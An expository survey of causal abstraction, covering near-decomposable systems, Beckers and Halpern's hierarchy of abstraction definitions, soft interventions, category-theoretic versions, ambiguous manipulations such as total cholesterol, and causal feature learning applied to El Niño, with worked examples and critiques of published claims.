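Economists asked when one variable can stand in for many in a changing system long before the theory of exact transformations. In *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, Ando and Simon (1961) studied systems whose variables fall into groups, with strong links within each group and weak links between groups. They showed that such systems, which they called nearly decomposable, can be approximated by a set of independent groups plus an aggregate system with one variable per group.

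Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, illustrates this with a building that exchanges no heat with the outside. Thick walls separate its rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. The cubicles start at different temperatures. After several hours, those within a room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ. After several days, the whole building has nearly a single temperature. Each room behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run it responds only to their overall state. Once the cubicles within each room have evened out, one temperature per room is enough to describe how the building changes.

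This adds an intermediate timescale to the equilibrium theorem, which has only the full process and its final state. It also gives a way to aggregate variables whose effects are unequal. Iwasaki and Bhandari, in *Formal Basis for Commonsense Abstraction of Dynamic Systems*, work through an example with four species in two groups. Ignoring the weak links to the other group, whose coefficients are at most 0.003, the populations of species a and b change at these rates:

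- rate of change of a = −50a + 23b
- rate of change of b = −a − 0.1b

The columns sum to −51 and 22.9, so the total population's rate of change depends heavily on its mix of species. But the group quickly approaches fixed proportions, about 32% a and 68% b. Substituting these into the sum of the two equations gives a single equation in which the total falls at a rate of about 0.565 times its size. The group approaches these proportions about 88 times as fast as the total declines. After 0.1 units of time, less than 1% of the initial deviation remains, while a group that started in those proportions has lost only about 5% of its total.

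The approximation requires both weak links between groups and a clear separation of speeds. Iwasaki and Bhandari require the slowest process in every group to be slower than all the other processes in any group. Otherwise one group could still be changing internally when the aggregate equations require it to have settled. Simon admits that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but holds that such systems are far from rare in nature. His evidence consists of examples, and one needs an exception. Most prices depend strongly on only a few others, but household consumption has strong links to most of the economy.

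Near-decomposability does not ensure that an intervention on the aggregate has a definite effect, even after the group has settled again. Suppose someone sets the total population of a and b to 100. If all 100 are b, the group soon follows the path of a settled group that started at 148, but if there are 50 of each, it follows the path of one that started at 72. The building avoids this problem if all its cubicles are the same size. Heat that leaves one cubicle for another stays in the room, so a short burst from a heater raises the room's average temperature by the same amount wherever the heater stands, apart from the small leak through the walls.

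## Stricter definitions of abstraction

Dropping variables, averaging them and waiting for equilibrium all give recognizable simplifications of the original model, but the definition of an exact transformation also admits pairs of unrelated models. Beckers and Halpern therefore propose four increasingly strict definitions: uniform transformation, tau-abstraction, strong abstraction and constructive abstraction. Later authors have extended these definitions to broader kinds of intervention and restated them in the language of category theory.

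### Matching in every context

Beckers and Halpern show that one can make any causal model an exact transformation of any other by choosing suitable probabilities and allowed interventions. For example, suppose that Cheryl is certain to have no deficiency, no banana and no migraine, that both light bulbs in the room are certain to be on in daylight, and that the only allowed intervention in either model is to do nothing. If tau maps every possible morning to the room with both bulbs on in daylight, both routes to a high-level prediction give that state with probability 1. The model of the room is then an exact transformation of the model of Cheryl's mornings, and a similar map works in the other direction.

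They trace the problem to contexts with probability zero, in which the high-level model can do anything. A uniform transformation uses the same tau and omega for every distribution over low-level contexts, and for each one there must be a distribution over high-level contexts that makes the transformation exact.

Beckers and Halpern prove that this is equivalent to a condition that doesn't mention probability. Write M_L(u, i) for the state that the low-level model reaches in context u under intervention i, and M_H for the same thing in the high-level model. Every low-level context u must have a high-level counterpart, tau_U(u), such that

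tau(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(tau_U(u), omega(i)) for every allowed intervention i.

To see why, we can put all the probability on a single context u. The low-level model then has one definite outcome under each intervention, so the high-level model must too. The proof assumes that the set of interventions is countable, which guarantees that at least one high-level context produces the right outcome for all of them at once. Conversely, if every context has a counterpart, we can move the probability of each context to its counterpart, and the distributions will match.

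In the gas grill example, suppose the detailed model has an exogenous factor for oxygen, while the coarse model has only the gas, the igniter and the flame. If oxygen is present with probability 1, the coarse model is an exact transformation. But it fails the stricter condition of uniformity, because turning on the gas and the igniter without oxygen produces no flame, while the coarse model predicts one in every context.

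Beckers and Halpern write that uniform transformations also exclude their pair of unrelated models, but this is mistaken for the maps they give. If tau maps every morning to the state where both bulbs are on in daylight, the context that produces this state can be the counterpart of every context in Cheryl's model. Excluding the pair requires a restriction on tau itself.

### Letting tau determine the interventions

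Beckers and Halpern give two further examples of what can go wrong, stated with abstract variables. Suppose instead that a hallway has two lamps. In the linked model, the second lamp copies the first, and the only allowed interventions are turning the first lamp on or off. In the separate model, each lamp has its own switch, and the only allowed interventions are turning both lamps on or both off. Tau leaves the state of the lamps unchanged, and omega translates "turn the first lamp on" as "turn both lamps on". Every allowed intervention leaves both lamps on or both off, so each model is a uniform transformation of the other, even though the first lamp affects the second only in the linked model.

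Beckers and Halpern accept that the models behave alike for these interventions, but they object to omega. Since tau changes nothing, turning on the first lamp in one model should correspond to turning on the first lamp in the other. Under that translation the models behave differently, because the second lamp might stay off in the separate model.

In the other example, the supposedly coarse model is a copy of the detailed hallway model with an added variable for power cuts, which tau always sets to "no power cut". The new equations could make the lamps shine brighter during a power cut, and no comparison between the models would reveal the mistake.

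A tau-abstraction avoids both problems. Tau must be surjective, so every high-level state represents at least one low-level state, and omega is no longer a free choice. To translate a low-level intervention:

- List all the low-level states that agree with it, including states that the equations would never produce.
- Apply tau to each of them.
- Look for a high-level intervention that exactly the resulting high-level states agree with. There is at most one, and if there is none, the low-level intervention has no translation.

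John Wentworth, in *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, a review of Beckers and Halpern's paper, describes the condition as running in both directions. Every low-level state that fits the low-level intervention must give a high-level state that fits the translation, and every high-level state that fits the translation must come from such a low-level state. In the referendum with 99 voters, this gives the following translations:

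| Low-level intervention | High-level states that remain possible | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | All | Do nothing |
| Run the first advertisement | All those in which it runs | Run the first advertisement |
| Fix all 33 votes in a group, 20 of them "yes" | All those in which the group's total is 20 | Set the group's total to 20 |
| Make one member of a group vote "yes" | All those in which the group's total is between 1 and 33 | None |

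The last intervention rules out a total of 0 without fixing the total, which no high-level intervention does. With exact transformations, the modeller had to leave interventions on individual votes off the list of allowed interventions, but here tau excludes them.

A tau-abstraction must also meet three other conditions: every low-level context has a matching high-level context, every high-level context matches at least one low-level context, and the allowed high-level interventions are exactly the translations of the allowed low-level ones. Order preservation, which Rubenstein and colleagues added to exclude the gambler's misleading bets, now follows automatically. Extending a low-level intervention to set more variables narrows the possible low-level states, so it cannot add possible high-level states. The translation of the extended intervention must therefore keep everything that the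 translation of the original one set.

The modeller can still choose a short list of interventions. If the only allowed intervention is to do nothing, a model in which bananas cause Cheryl's deficiency can be a tau-abstraction of the correct one, because tau only needs to pair up contexts that produce the same morning.

### Strong abstraction

Strong abstraction removes the lists of allowed interventions. Every possible high-level intervention must be the translation of some low-level one, and the two models must agree for every low-level intervention that has a translation. Whether one model is a strong abstraction of another then depends only on their variables, their equations and tau.

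Beckers and Halpern show that useful coarse models can fail the first of these requirements. Take a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, each black or white. The coarse model counts the black pixels in the upper half and the black pixels in the left half, so each count is between 0 and 5,000. The two halves share a quarter of the grid, which has 2,500 pixels. If an intervention fixes every pixel in the upper half, and q of the pixels in the shared quarter are black, the left-hand count must be between q and q + 2,500. No low-level intervention can therefore set the upper count and still let the left-hand count take any value from 0 to 5,000.

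One can still set both counts together by fixing all 7,500 pixels in the two halves. If we exclude impossible pairs of counts, such as 5,000 and 0, from the high-level states, the coarse model is a tau-abstraction but not a strong one. A tau-abstraction may be enough for someone who wants a visual effect that depends on both counts. Replacing the two counts with a single count of black pixels among the 7,500 gives a strong abstraction, but it no longer records how the black pixels are distributed between the halves.

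The model of a moving object's kinetic and potential energy fails the second requirement because of interventions on mass alone. An object of any given mass can have any combination of the two energies, given a suitable velocity and height, so setting the mass translates to doing nothing in the coarse model. But setting the mass can change both energies, and under strong abstraction the modeller can't leave it off the list of allowed interventions.

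The coarse model can't represent the effect on potential energy even when an intervention sets mass and velocity together, because it has no link between kinetic and potential energy. An object of 2 kilograms at 1 metre per second and one of 0.5 kilograms at 2 metres per second both have 1 joule of kinetic energy, but at the same height the heavier one has four times as much potential energy. The coarse model is still a tau-abstraction if the list of allowed interventions leaves such interventions out.

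The two sheds with a shared floodlight fail in the same way, because switching the floodlight off translates to doing nothing.

### Constructive abstraction

A constructive abstraction is a strong abstraction in which tau computes each high-level variable only from its own group of low-level variables. The groups don't overlap. Some low-level variables may belong to no group, and the coarse model leaves them out. The referendum fits this pattern because each group total depends only on the votes of that group's 33 members. The two pixel counts don't fit it, because both depend on the shared quarter. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstractions to be the most common kind in practice.

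They count the averaging theorem among their examples, but it doesn't strictly meet their definition, because setting just one input translates to doing nothing and strong abstraction doesn't let the modeller exclude that intervention. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by translating only interventions that set whole groups.

Geiger and colleagues also prove that any map of this kind is a combination of three operations: dropping variables, merging variables and merging values. In the referendum, we can merge a group's 33 votes into one variable with 2³³ values, one for each pattern of votes. We can then merge the patterns that have the same total, which leaves 34 values.

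Merging values is safe only if they have the same effects. Geiger and colleagues mention a philosopher's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. Crimson and scarlet targets both make it peck, so a model of its behavior can treat them as one value. Their own worked example is less successful. It is a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, X₁ and X₂, with three intermediate variables:

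- Y₁ = X₁ − X₂, or 0 if that is negative
- Y₂ = X₂ − X₁, or 0 if that is negative
- Y₃ = X₁ + X₂

The output is half the sum of the three intermediate values. For inputs 7 and 3, these values are 4, 0 and 10, so the output is 7. Geiger and colleagues drop Y₃, merge Y₁ and Y₂ into a pair, then replace the pair with a single yes-or-no variable for whether the first number is at least as large as the second. The final model outputs the first number if the answer is yes and the second if it is no.

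They present each step as a constructive abstraction, but the last step fails if we can set the pair directly. The pairs (4, 0) and (1, 0) both count as "yes". With inputs 3 and 7, setting the pair to (4, 0) gives an output of 7 and setting it to (1, 0) gives 5.5, but the final model outputs 3 in both cases. The final model is correct only while the inputs determine the pair.

### Is every strong abstraction constructive?

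Beckers and Halpern conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive, meaning that each high-level variable is determined by its own group of low-level variables. This may require a few minor technical conditions, which they didn't specify. If the conjecture is true, a modeller who wanted a strong abstraction would only need to search through ways of grouping variables.

Wentworth doubted this because of cases where the variables' values determine which variables belong together. The original example was a fluid made of colliding particles. A low-level model can track each particle, while the fluid model has a density at each place. Which particles contribute to that density depends on where they are. Wentworth later withdrew the example after finding that the fluid model is not a tau-abstraction of the particle model. A researcher who commented on the review had also tried to find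 counterexamples, but each one either was not a strong abstraction or contained a causal cycle.

Wentworth then proposed another counterexample, based on scrambled variables. To illustrate it, suppose Ann and Ben take a test, and each person's mark depends only on how long they studied. An office puts the marks into two numbered envelopes and tosses a coin to decide whose mark goes into which envelope. The low-level model's variables are the two study times, the coin toss and the contents of each envelope. The high-level model's variables are the two study times and Ann's and Ben's marks.

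Reading Ann's mark requires the coin and the envelope it points to. Fixing the coin and then changing the contents of her envelope sets her mark without changing Ben's. Changing an envelope without fixing the coin has no translation unless it happens to fix both marks, and fixing the coin alone changes neither mark. The high-level model is therefore a strong abstraction, but tau is not constructive because both marks depend on the coin.

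Wentworth left open whether a different tau could make the same pair of models a constructive abstraction. No tau can do so in this version with two envelopes. Only the envelopes' contents depend on other variables, so each mark would need its own envelope, but the coin can always put the other person's mark in it. The conjecture therefore needs at least a condition that excludes such cases.

Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, offer another kind of counterexample, in which the high-level variables are new directions in the space of low-level values. Their examples would need a wider notion of intervention to count as counterexamples. In a simple case, the low-level model has two numbers, A and B, and the coarse model has their sum and their difference. The low-level variables can't be divided into a separate group for each coarse variable, since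 both coarse variables depend on both numbers. But the coarse model is also not a strong abstraction in Beckers and Halpern's sense, because no intervention that fixes A, B or both sets the sum and leaves the difference free. Fixing A at 3, for example, forces the sum and the difference to add up to 6, and fixing both A and B sets both coarse variables. In their other example, three coarse variables represent directions in a plane, so tau can't produce every combination of the three values and is not surjective.

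### Replacing and modifying equations

*Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (Massidda, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) extends tau-abstraction from hard interventions, which set a variable to a constant, to soft interventions, which replace the variable's equation with another equation. In this version, the new equation may use only the causes that the old one had.

Their example of a binary adder shows why hard interventions are not enough. The low-level model adds two bits and stores the answer as two binary digits, while the high-level model stores it as one number, Y₃ = Y₁ + Y₂. Fixing the last binary digit at 1 makes the answer 3 when both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. Setting Y₃ to a constant can't represent this, so the hard intervention in the low-level model corresponds to a soft intervention in the high-level model, which changes the equation to Y₃ = 2Y₁Y₂ + 1.

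With soft interventions, however, tau may no longer determine a single translation. Massidda and colleagues give an example with whole numbers X₁, X₂ and X₃, in which the coarse model records only whether each is even or odd. The equations never make X₁ and X₂ both odd. Suppose someone replaces the equation for X₃ with X₃ = X₁ + X₂. There are two candidate equations for the coarse model:

- X₃ is even if X₁ and X₂ are both even or both odd.
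- X₃ is even only if X₁ and X₂ are both even.

These equations differ only when X₁ and X₂ are both odd, so they make the same predictions in every context. But if someone also set X₁ and X₂ to odd numbers, only the equation that covers that case would be correct.

Massidda and colleagues solve this by comparing the equations themselves. Applying the low-level equations and then tau must give the same result as applying tau and then the high-level equations, for every combination of variable values, including those that never arise. This requirement makes the translation unique. If each high-level variable has its own set of low-level variables, the requirement also gives a formula for the new high-level equation. The formula takes any low-level values that tau maps to the given high-level values, applies the altered low-level equations, and converts the result with tau. Given tau, one can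 therefore test an abstraction without searching for omega.

Geiger and colleagues go further and allow an intervention to modify the existing equation. Suppose we want to set the sum of A and B to 10 and leave their difference as it would have been. If A and B would have been 3 and 1, the intervention makes them 6 and 4. If they would have been 5 and 1, it makes them 7 and 3. The intervention is a rule for altering whatever values the equations produce, so we can apply it without knowing the equations. Geiger and colleagues want this generality because neural networks often spread a single concept over many neurons.

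Arbitrary changes would be hard to interpret as interventions on anything in particular. Geiger and colleagues therefore single out families of changes that combine like hard interventions. Changes to different targets must give the same result in either order, and a later change to the same target must override an earlier one. Setting individual digits of a number satisfies both conditions, so one can treat each digit as a variable. Flipping a binary variable doesn't, because flipping it twice restores the original value. If the second flip overrode the first, the result would be the same as flipping once.

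### Abstraction in category theory

Category theory studies mathematical objects through the transformations between them and how those transformations combine. Rischel and Weichwald use it because they want abstractions that people can chain together. Their main tool is the natural transformation, a family of maps between two models for which mapping before or after a process gives the same result, for every relevant process.

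Zennaro's *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (2022) compares the definitions by separating an abstraction into a map between low-level and high-level variables and a map between their values. Rubenstein and colleagues, like Beckers and Halpern, start from the map between values, so their definitions constrain the causal arrows only indirectly, through predictions about interventions. Eigil Rischel's 2020 definition specifies both maps. The modeller chooses the relevant low-level variables, assigns each to a high-level variable, and gives a surjective map of values for each high-level variable. The assignment of variables resembles the grouping in a constructive abstraction.

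Jun Otsuka and Hayato Saigo's definition also constrains the arrows. Zennaro explains that every low-level variable must have a high-level counterpart, and that the map must preserve the direction of causes. If smoking causes tar deposits and tar causes cancer in the detailed model, the coarse model can't make cancer a cause of smoking. But Englberger and Dhami object that the definition also excludes ordinary simplifications. It doesn't straightforwardly allow merging a chain of three variables into one, because that would require a map from each variable's value alone to a value of all three together. They also argue that it doesn't allow dropping the middle variable of a chain. Lorenz and Tull consider the definition better suited to equivalent models than to genuine abstractions.

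Englberger and Dhami's own definition allows both merging and dropping variables, but one can drop a variable only if it has at most one child. Cheryl's potassium deficiency affects both her breakfast and her migraines, so one could not drop it. For such cases they use graphs with a special edge between variables that share an unobserved cause.

Lorenz and Tull distinguish two directions in which an abstraction can translate questions about a model. Exact transformations translate specific low-level interventions upward. A constructive abstraction can instead translate a high-level question downward, without yet choosing any values. For example, "what happens if we set this group's total?" becomes "what happens if we set these 33 votes?" Lorenz and Tull argue that this downward translation is more fundamental for several common definitions.

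Lorenz and Tull also propose a stricter form of constructive abstraction. The coarse model must give the right answers about interventions, and each of its mechanisms must also correspond to a particular arrangement of low-level mechanisms. They report that Englberger and Dhami's definition, after a correction, is equivalent to theirs. They leave open how often typical abstractions meet this condition, and note that researchers have not agreed on which definition suits which situation.

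The table lists the main definitions, with examples of what each excludes.

| Definition | What it requires | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Exact transformation | Matching distributions for every allowed intervention, with a surjective and order-preserving omega | Coarse models that mispredict an allowed intervention |
| Uniform transformation | A matching high-level context for every low-level context | A grill model that is right only because oxygen is certain |
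| Tau-abstraction | Also a surjective tau that determines omega | Cheryl's mornings as a model of the room; linked lamps as a model of separate ones; the added power-cut variable |
| Strong abstraction | All high-level interventions, and agreement wherever a translation exists | The two pixel counts; the two energies; the two sheds |
| Constructive abstraction | Also a separate group of low-level variables for each high-level variable | The marks in shuffled envelopes |
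| Soft abstraction (Massidda and colleagues) | Agreement between equations for all values, including those that never arise | Several translations of the same replaced equation |
| Exact transformation with modified equations (Geiger and colleagues) | Agreement for a family of changes that combine like hard interventions | Families that include changes such as flipping a variable |
| Otsuka and Saigo's definition | A high-level counterpart for every low-level variable, with causal directions preserved | Reversed arrows, and also some ordinary merging and dropping |
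| Mechanism-level constructive abstraction (Lorenz and Tull) | A low-level counterpart for each high-level mechanism | Constructive abstractions that give the right answers without matching mechanisms |

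## Coarse interventions that can be carried out in many ways

One coarse intervention usually corresponds to many detailed ones. There are about 573 million ways to fix the 33 votes in one of the referendum's groups so that the group's total is 20, and they all have the same effect on the result. But once the wind has changed, the effect of setting mean emissions to 2 depends on how much each power station emits.

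Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), call an intervention on a variable ambiguous if the chosen value does not determine the values of the underlying causes. Its effect on an outcome is determinate if that effect is the same however the intervention is carried out. Both interventions above are ambiguous, but only the one on votes has a determinate effect.

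### Total cholesterol

Spirtes and Scheines illustrate the problem with a stylised model of heart disease. Blood carries two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL. In the model, LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it. Each is either high or low, and total cholesterol is medium if exactly one of them is high.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 0.4 |
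| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 8% | 0.3 |

Suppose someone with low LDL and low HDL changes diet. One diet raises LDL and another raises HDL. Both raise total cholesterol from low to medium, but the first raises the risk of heart disease from 0.4 to 0.8 and the second lowers it to 0.1. A coarse model that contains only total cholesterol and heart disease represents both diets as setting the total to medium. It makes one prediction for that intervention, so it must be wrong about at least one diet.

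A randomized trial wouldn't reveal the problem. If everyone in the treatment group followed the HDL diet, the trial would correctly find a risk of 0.1, but it wouldn't show that another diet producing the same total cholesterol would give a risk of 0.8. According to Rubenstein and colleagues, real trials that used diets to change total cholesterol reached contradictory conclusions about heart disease because of this kind of mistake.

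Genetic studies and drug trials have since weakened the claim that raising HDL protects against heart disease, but the logical point doesn't depend on that claim. If HDL had no effect, one diet would still double the risk and the other would leave it at 0.4, although both would raise total cholesterol equally.

Whether an effect is determinate also depends on which outcome is considered. In another version of the model, the risk of heart disease is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8 when total cholesterol is low, medium or high, regardless of how much of it is HDL, so setting the total to medium has a determinate effect on heart disease. But HDL also causes a second disease, with probability 0.9 if HDL is high and 0.2 if it is low, and the same intervention has no determinate effect on that one. A model that left out the second disease could safely use total cholesterol as a variable.

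Ambiguity also affects methods that infer causes from data. In Spirtes and Scheines' example, an algorithm that assumes all interventions are unambiguous returns the result that changing total cholesterol has no effect on the second disease, even though the HDL diet raises the probability of that disease from 0.2 to 0.9. An algorithm that allows for ambiguity returns "can't tell" instead.

### The condition for merging states

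In *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, Xia and Bareinboim (2025) formalize the rule that merging values is safe only if they have the same effects. Their abstract invariance condition applies to any two low-level states that tau maps to the same high-level state. In any given context, applying the low-level equations to each state and then tau to the results must give answers that agree on every high-level variable. The low-level results may differ, as long as tau discards the difference.

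A weaker version, exact transformation, compares only probabilities. Suppose two pills each cure half of all patients, but each cures exactly the patients the other would not. A model that merges them into "takes a pill" correctly predicts a cure rate of one half for both, so it can be an exact transformation. It can't be a tau-abstraction, because the pills have different effects on every patient. The weaker version is enough to predict cure rates, but not to tell a patient whom one pill failed to cure whether the other would have worked.

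Xia and Bareinboim point out that researchers who use an abstraction generally assume the condition holds, and can rarely verify it because they don't know the true low-level equations. They also expect it to fail when someone compresses data without considering effects, since it fails whenever the compression discards a detail that matters later.

### Grouping states by their effects

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, construct coarse variables that meet the probabilistic version of the condition by design. They group two low-level states together if setting the system to either one gives the same outcome probabilities. The coarse variable records only which group a state belongs to.

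Doing this by experiment alone would usually be hopeless, because their low-level states are images, and there are about 10³⁰ black-and-white images of just 10 by 10 pixels. They therefore start with data collected without intervening, and group images by how well they predict the outcome.

In their main example, an image may contain a vertical bar, a horizontal bar, both or neither, and someone who sees it may respond by, say, pressing a button. A hidden factor is present half the time. It puts a vertical bar in the image and separately makes the person more likely to press the button. The horizontal bar appears independently, also half the time, and itself makes pressing more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of pressing is 0.1, plus 0.4 if the hidden factor is present and another 0.3 if the image has a horizontal bar.

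| Image | Probability of pressing, in data without interventions | Probability of pressing, if an experimenter chooses the image |
|---|---|---|
| No bars | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Vertical only | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Horizontal only | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.6 |

When an experimenter chooses the image, the image carries no information about the hidden factor, so that factor adds 0.2 on average in every row. The images form four groups according to what they predict in the data, but only two according to their effects. The vertical bar predicts pressing without causing it, as a barometer predicts the weather.

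Here we can get the causal groups by merging groups from the data. Chalupka and colleagues proved in their Causal Coarsening Theorem that this is almost always possible. An experimenter can then test one image from each of the four groups and merge the groups whose images have the same effect, which takes four experiments instead of 10³⁰. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) extends the theorem to cases where the outcome also has many low-level states to group.

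"Almost always" here means that the exceptions have measure zero, but an exception is easy to construct. If the horizontal bar adds 0.4 instead of 0.3, the observed probability of pressing is 0.5 both for images with only a vertical bar and for images with only a horizontal bar. They therefore fall in the same observational group, even though their effects are 0.3 and 0.7. An experimenter who tested one image and applied the result to the whole group would be wrong about half of it.

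Whether such exceptions are rare depends on what we hold fixed. The 2014 theorem is about all models that produce a given set of groups in the data. That wording doesn't work, because whenever the two single-bar images in this example predict the same probability, the horizontal bar adds exactly as much as the hidden factor does, so the images have different effects unless neither adds anything. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) restates a later version of the theorem, which holds fixed the causal groups and the pattern of hidden common causes. In this version the exceptions are rare, because two images with different effects predict the same probability only by exact coincidence. With limited data, however, near-coincidences also cause trouble, since it takes many observations to distinguish a probability of 0.50 from one of 0.49.

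*Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020) describes the theorem as showing that one can almost always learn the causal groups from observational rather than experimental data. This claim is too strong, because in the example the experimenter can't tell from the observational data alone that the vertical bar has no effect, and still needs the four experiments to find out.

### El Niño

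In *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016) tried the method on real data. El Niño is a recurring warming of the equatorial Pacific, usually defined as an average sea surface temperature more than 0.5°C above normal in a certain region. They tested whether an algorithm could discover this category from maps of winds and sea temperatures without any information about past El Niños.

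They used 13,140 pairs of maps from 1979 to 2014. Each pair shows a week's average winds and sea temperatures at 495 points. The algorithm works in three steps:

- Train a neural network to predict the temperature map from the wind map.
- Group wind maps that lead to similar predictions.
- Group temperature maps by how likely they are with each group of winds.

Chalupka and colleagues asked for four groups of wind maps and four of temperature maps. One temperature group matched El Niño, with about 75% of its maps more than 0.5°C above normal in the defining region. Another matched La Niña, the corresponding cooling, with about 85% more than 0.5°C below normal. The El Niño group occurred only when winds near the equator were unusually westerly, and then about a quarter of the time. A standard clustering method, which groups maps that look alike, did not isolate El Niño and La Niña as well,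 even with 16 groups. When Chalupka and colleagues shuffled the weeks so that winds no longer matched temperatures, all four wind groups gave nearly the same predictions, as they should.

The study is good evidence that grouping by the relation between winds and temperatures recovers a category that climate scientists already use. It is weaker evidence that the wind groups are unambiguous causes. Chalupka and colleagues warn that their data are purely observational and that sea temperatures also affect winds. Their theorem covers only systems without such feedback, so it doesn't justify their claim that two wind maps in the same group are guaranteed to have the same effect on the temperature groups. The algorithm also compares only average predictions, so it could merge winds that lead to the same average temperatures but different probabilities of extremes.

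They suggest testing the groups in a detailed climate model by switching the winds from one group to another and checking whether El Niño becomes more likely. One could also switch between wind maps within a group, which should make no difference if the group is unambiguous.

### When merged states have different effects

If a coarse variable such as total cholesterol merges states with different effects, a researcher can split it. A model with separate variables for HDL and LDL gives the right risk for either diet, but it requires measurements of both. The researcher can't use it to determine what happened to a patient if the only record is that total cholesterol rose to medium. Sometimes a different coarse variable is enough. With the new wind, mean pollution is half of 2W₁ + W₂, so the regulator can replace mean emissions with this weighted sum and still have a single number.

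Another remedy is to forbid some implementations. If the allowed interventions include diets that raise LDL but none that raise HDL, setting the total to medium always gives a risk of 0.8. The coarse model is then correct for every allowed diet and does not cover the others. This works only if people can recognize and avoid the forbidden diets, which is difficult for someone who measures only the total.

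The researcher could also specify how likely each implementation is. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) call these probabilities an intervention distribution in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*. In their example, one could in principle set a room's temperature to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan will almost certainly warm the room fairly evenly. Beckers and colleagues use the probabilities to average a coarse model's errors over implementations instead of considering only the worst one.

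Suppose three quarters of the people who raise their total cholesterol to medium do it by raising LDL. Their average risk is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1, or about 0.63, which is higher than the population's 0.48. If a new drug changes the proportions so that only a quarter do it through LDL, the average falls to about 0.28. The same coarse intervention now appears protective, although nothing about the body has changed. An intervention distribution therefore supports predictions only while people keep choosing implementations in the same proportions. That assumption is risky if, for example, an AI system picks the implementation.

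In Xia and Bareinboim's account of lossy representations, meaning abstractions that discard relevant detail, a coarse intervention becomes a random choice among its low-level implementations, each weighted by how often it occurs naturally given the direct causes of the variable. If there are hidden common causes, the weights depend on those too. In Spirtes and Scheines' population, 32% of people have a medium total cholesterol through LDL and 12% through HDL, so the weights are 32/44 and 12/44, and the risk is 0.61.

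Their main example shows why the weights need to depend on direct causes. Two insurance companies each sell two cheap plans and an expensive one. The good cheap plan gets a claim approved with probability 0.9 and the bad one with probability 0.1. At the first company, 40% of customers have the good cheap plan and 10% have the bad one. At the second, the reverse is true. Under their definition, putting a customer on "a cheap plan" gives a 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 chance of approval at the first company and 0.26 at the second. The average across all customers is 0.5 if the companies have equal numbers of customers and about 0.6 if the first has 70% of them.

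In the detailed model, the company affects approval only through the plan. The coarse model needs an additional arrow from the company to approval, because knowing the company helps predict which cheap plan a customer has. Xia and Bareinboim prove which arrows one must add in general. They also give an algorithm that builds a coarse model from the detailed one, and show that this coarse model answers every question about interventions and counterfactuals correctly, given their definition of a coarse intervention.

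One experiment tested the additional arrows on images of handwritten digits, with a coarse variable that kept only whether an image was light or dark. The task was to estimate how changing the shade affects a label that depends on the image's color. A model without the additional arrow failed to learn the right answer even with more data. With the arrow, the errors shrank as the data grew and were smaller than those of a model trained on the full images.

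Xia and Bareinboim also consider a definition that uses the implementation closest to what would have happened anyway, so that a customer who would have bought the bad cheap plan gets that one. But this doesn't help with a customer who would have bought the expensive plan, and it requires information that is usually unavailable after an intervention. They also reject using the lowest or highest possible probability, because people who ask about the effect of a cheap plan are unlikely to mean either. That is reasonable for a typical effect, but someone who must rule out a bad outcome needs to know the highest possible risk. If nothing is known about the implementation, the most informative answer, according to Spirtes and Scheines, is the full set of possible effects.

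| Remedy | Predicted risk at medium total | Questions it can answer | Questions it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the total into HDL and LDL | 0.1 or 0.8, depending on the diet | The effect of either diet, or of any known mix | The effect of a change when only the total is known |
| Forbid diets that raise HDL | 0.8 | The effect of the allowed diets | The effect of forbidden diets |
| Specify an intervention distribution | 0.63, if three quarters act through LDL | The average effect while the proportions last | The effect of one particular diet, or of new proportions |
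| Use natural proportions (Xia and Bareinboim) | 0.61 | The average effect if implementations occur as they do naturally | The effect of a drug that favors one kind of cholesterol |
| Report all possible effects (Spirtes and Scheines) | 0.1 or 0.8 | The best and worst cases | How likely each case is |

### Conditional irrelevance

Philosophers of science use a related concept to explain how a high-level explanation can be good even though all the physical causation happens at the low level. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, calls it conditional irrelevance. The motions of a gas's molecules are relevant to its pressure, since changing them can change the pressure. But once we fix the volume and temperature, it makes almost no difference which molecules are moving at which speeds, so these details are irrelevant conditional on the high-level facts. By contrast, HDL and LDL remain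 relevant to heart disease after we fix total cholesterol.

Woodward defends an interventionist account of explanation, on which explanations describe what would happen under interventions. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, objected that such accounts recommend explanations at too low a level, or at so high a level that they are almost vacuous. Her objection predates Woodward's paper, but it can also be applied to conditional irrelevance. Some molecular detail nearly always makes a small difference, so a strict standard would require molecular explanations. A variable defined by its effects, however, meets the standard too easily. Given the variable "being in a state that gives a 0.8 risk of heart disease", all other details are irrelevant to the risk, but citing this variable hardly explains why someone became ill.

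*Autonomy generalised* builds on Woodward's account and replies to the first half of the objection. It treats the independence of a high-level explanation as a matter of degree, so some low-level details can matter while others don't. In a dense gas, for example, the forces between molecules affect the pressure, so a good explanation has to include them, but it can leave out each molecule's path.

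To guard against vacuous variables, one can require a variable to make finer details irrelevant to several effects at once. In the version of the cholesterol model where only the total affects heart disease, grouping states by their risk of heart disease merges the two medium states, but they still differ in their risk of the second disease. Temperature does much better because it makes most molecular detail irrelevant both to a gas's pressure and to how much the gas warms an object next to it. This requirement doesn't help when only one effect is of interest, so choosing a good explanation then takes some standard besides conditional irrelevance.

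## Models that are faithful for some questions and not others

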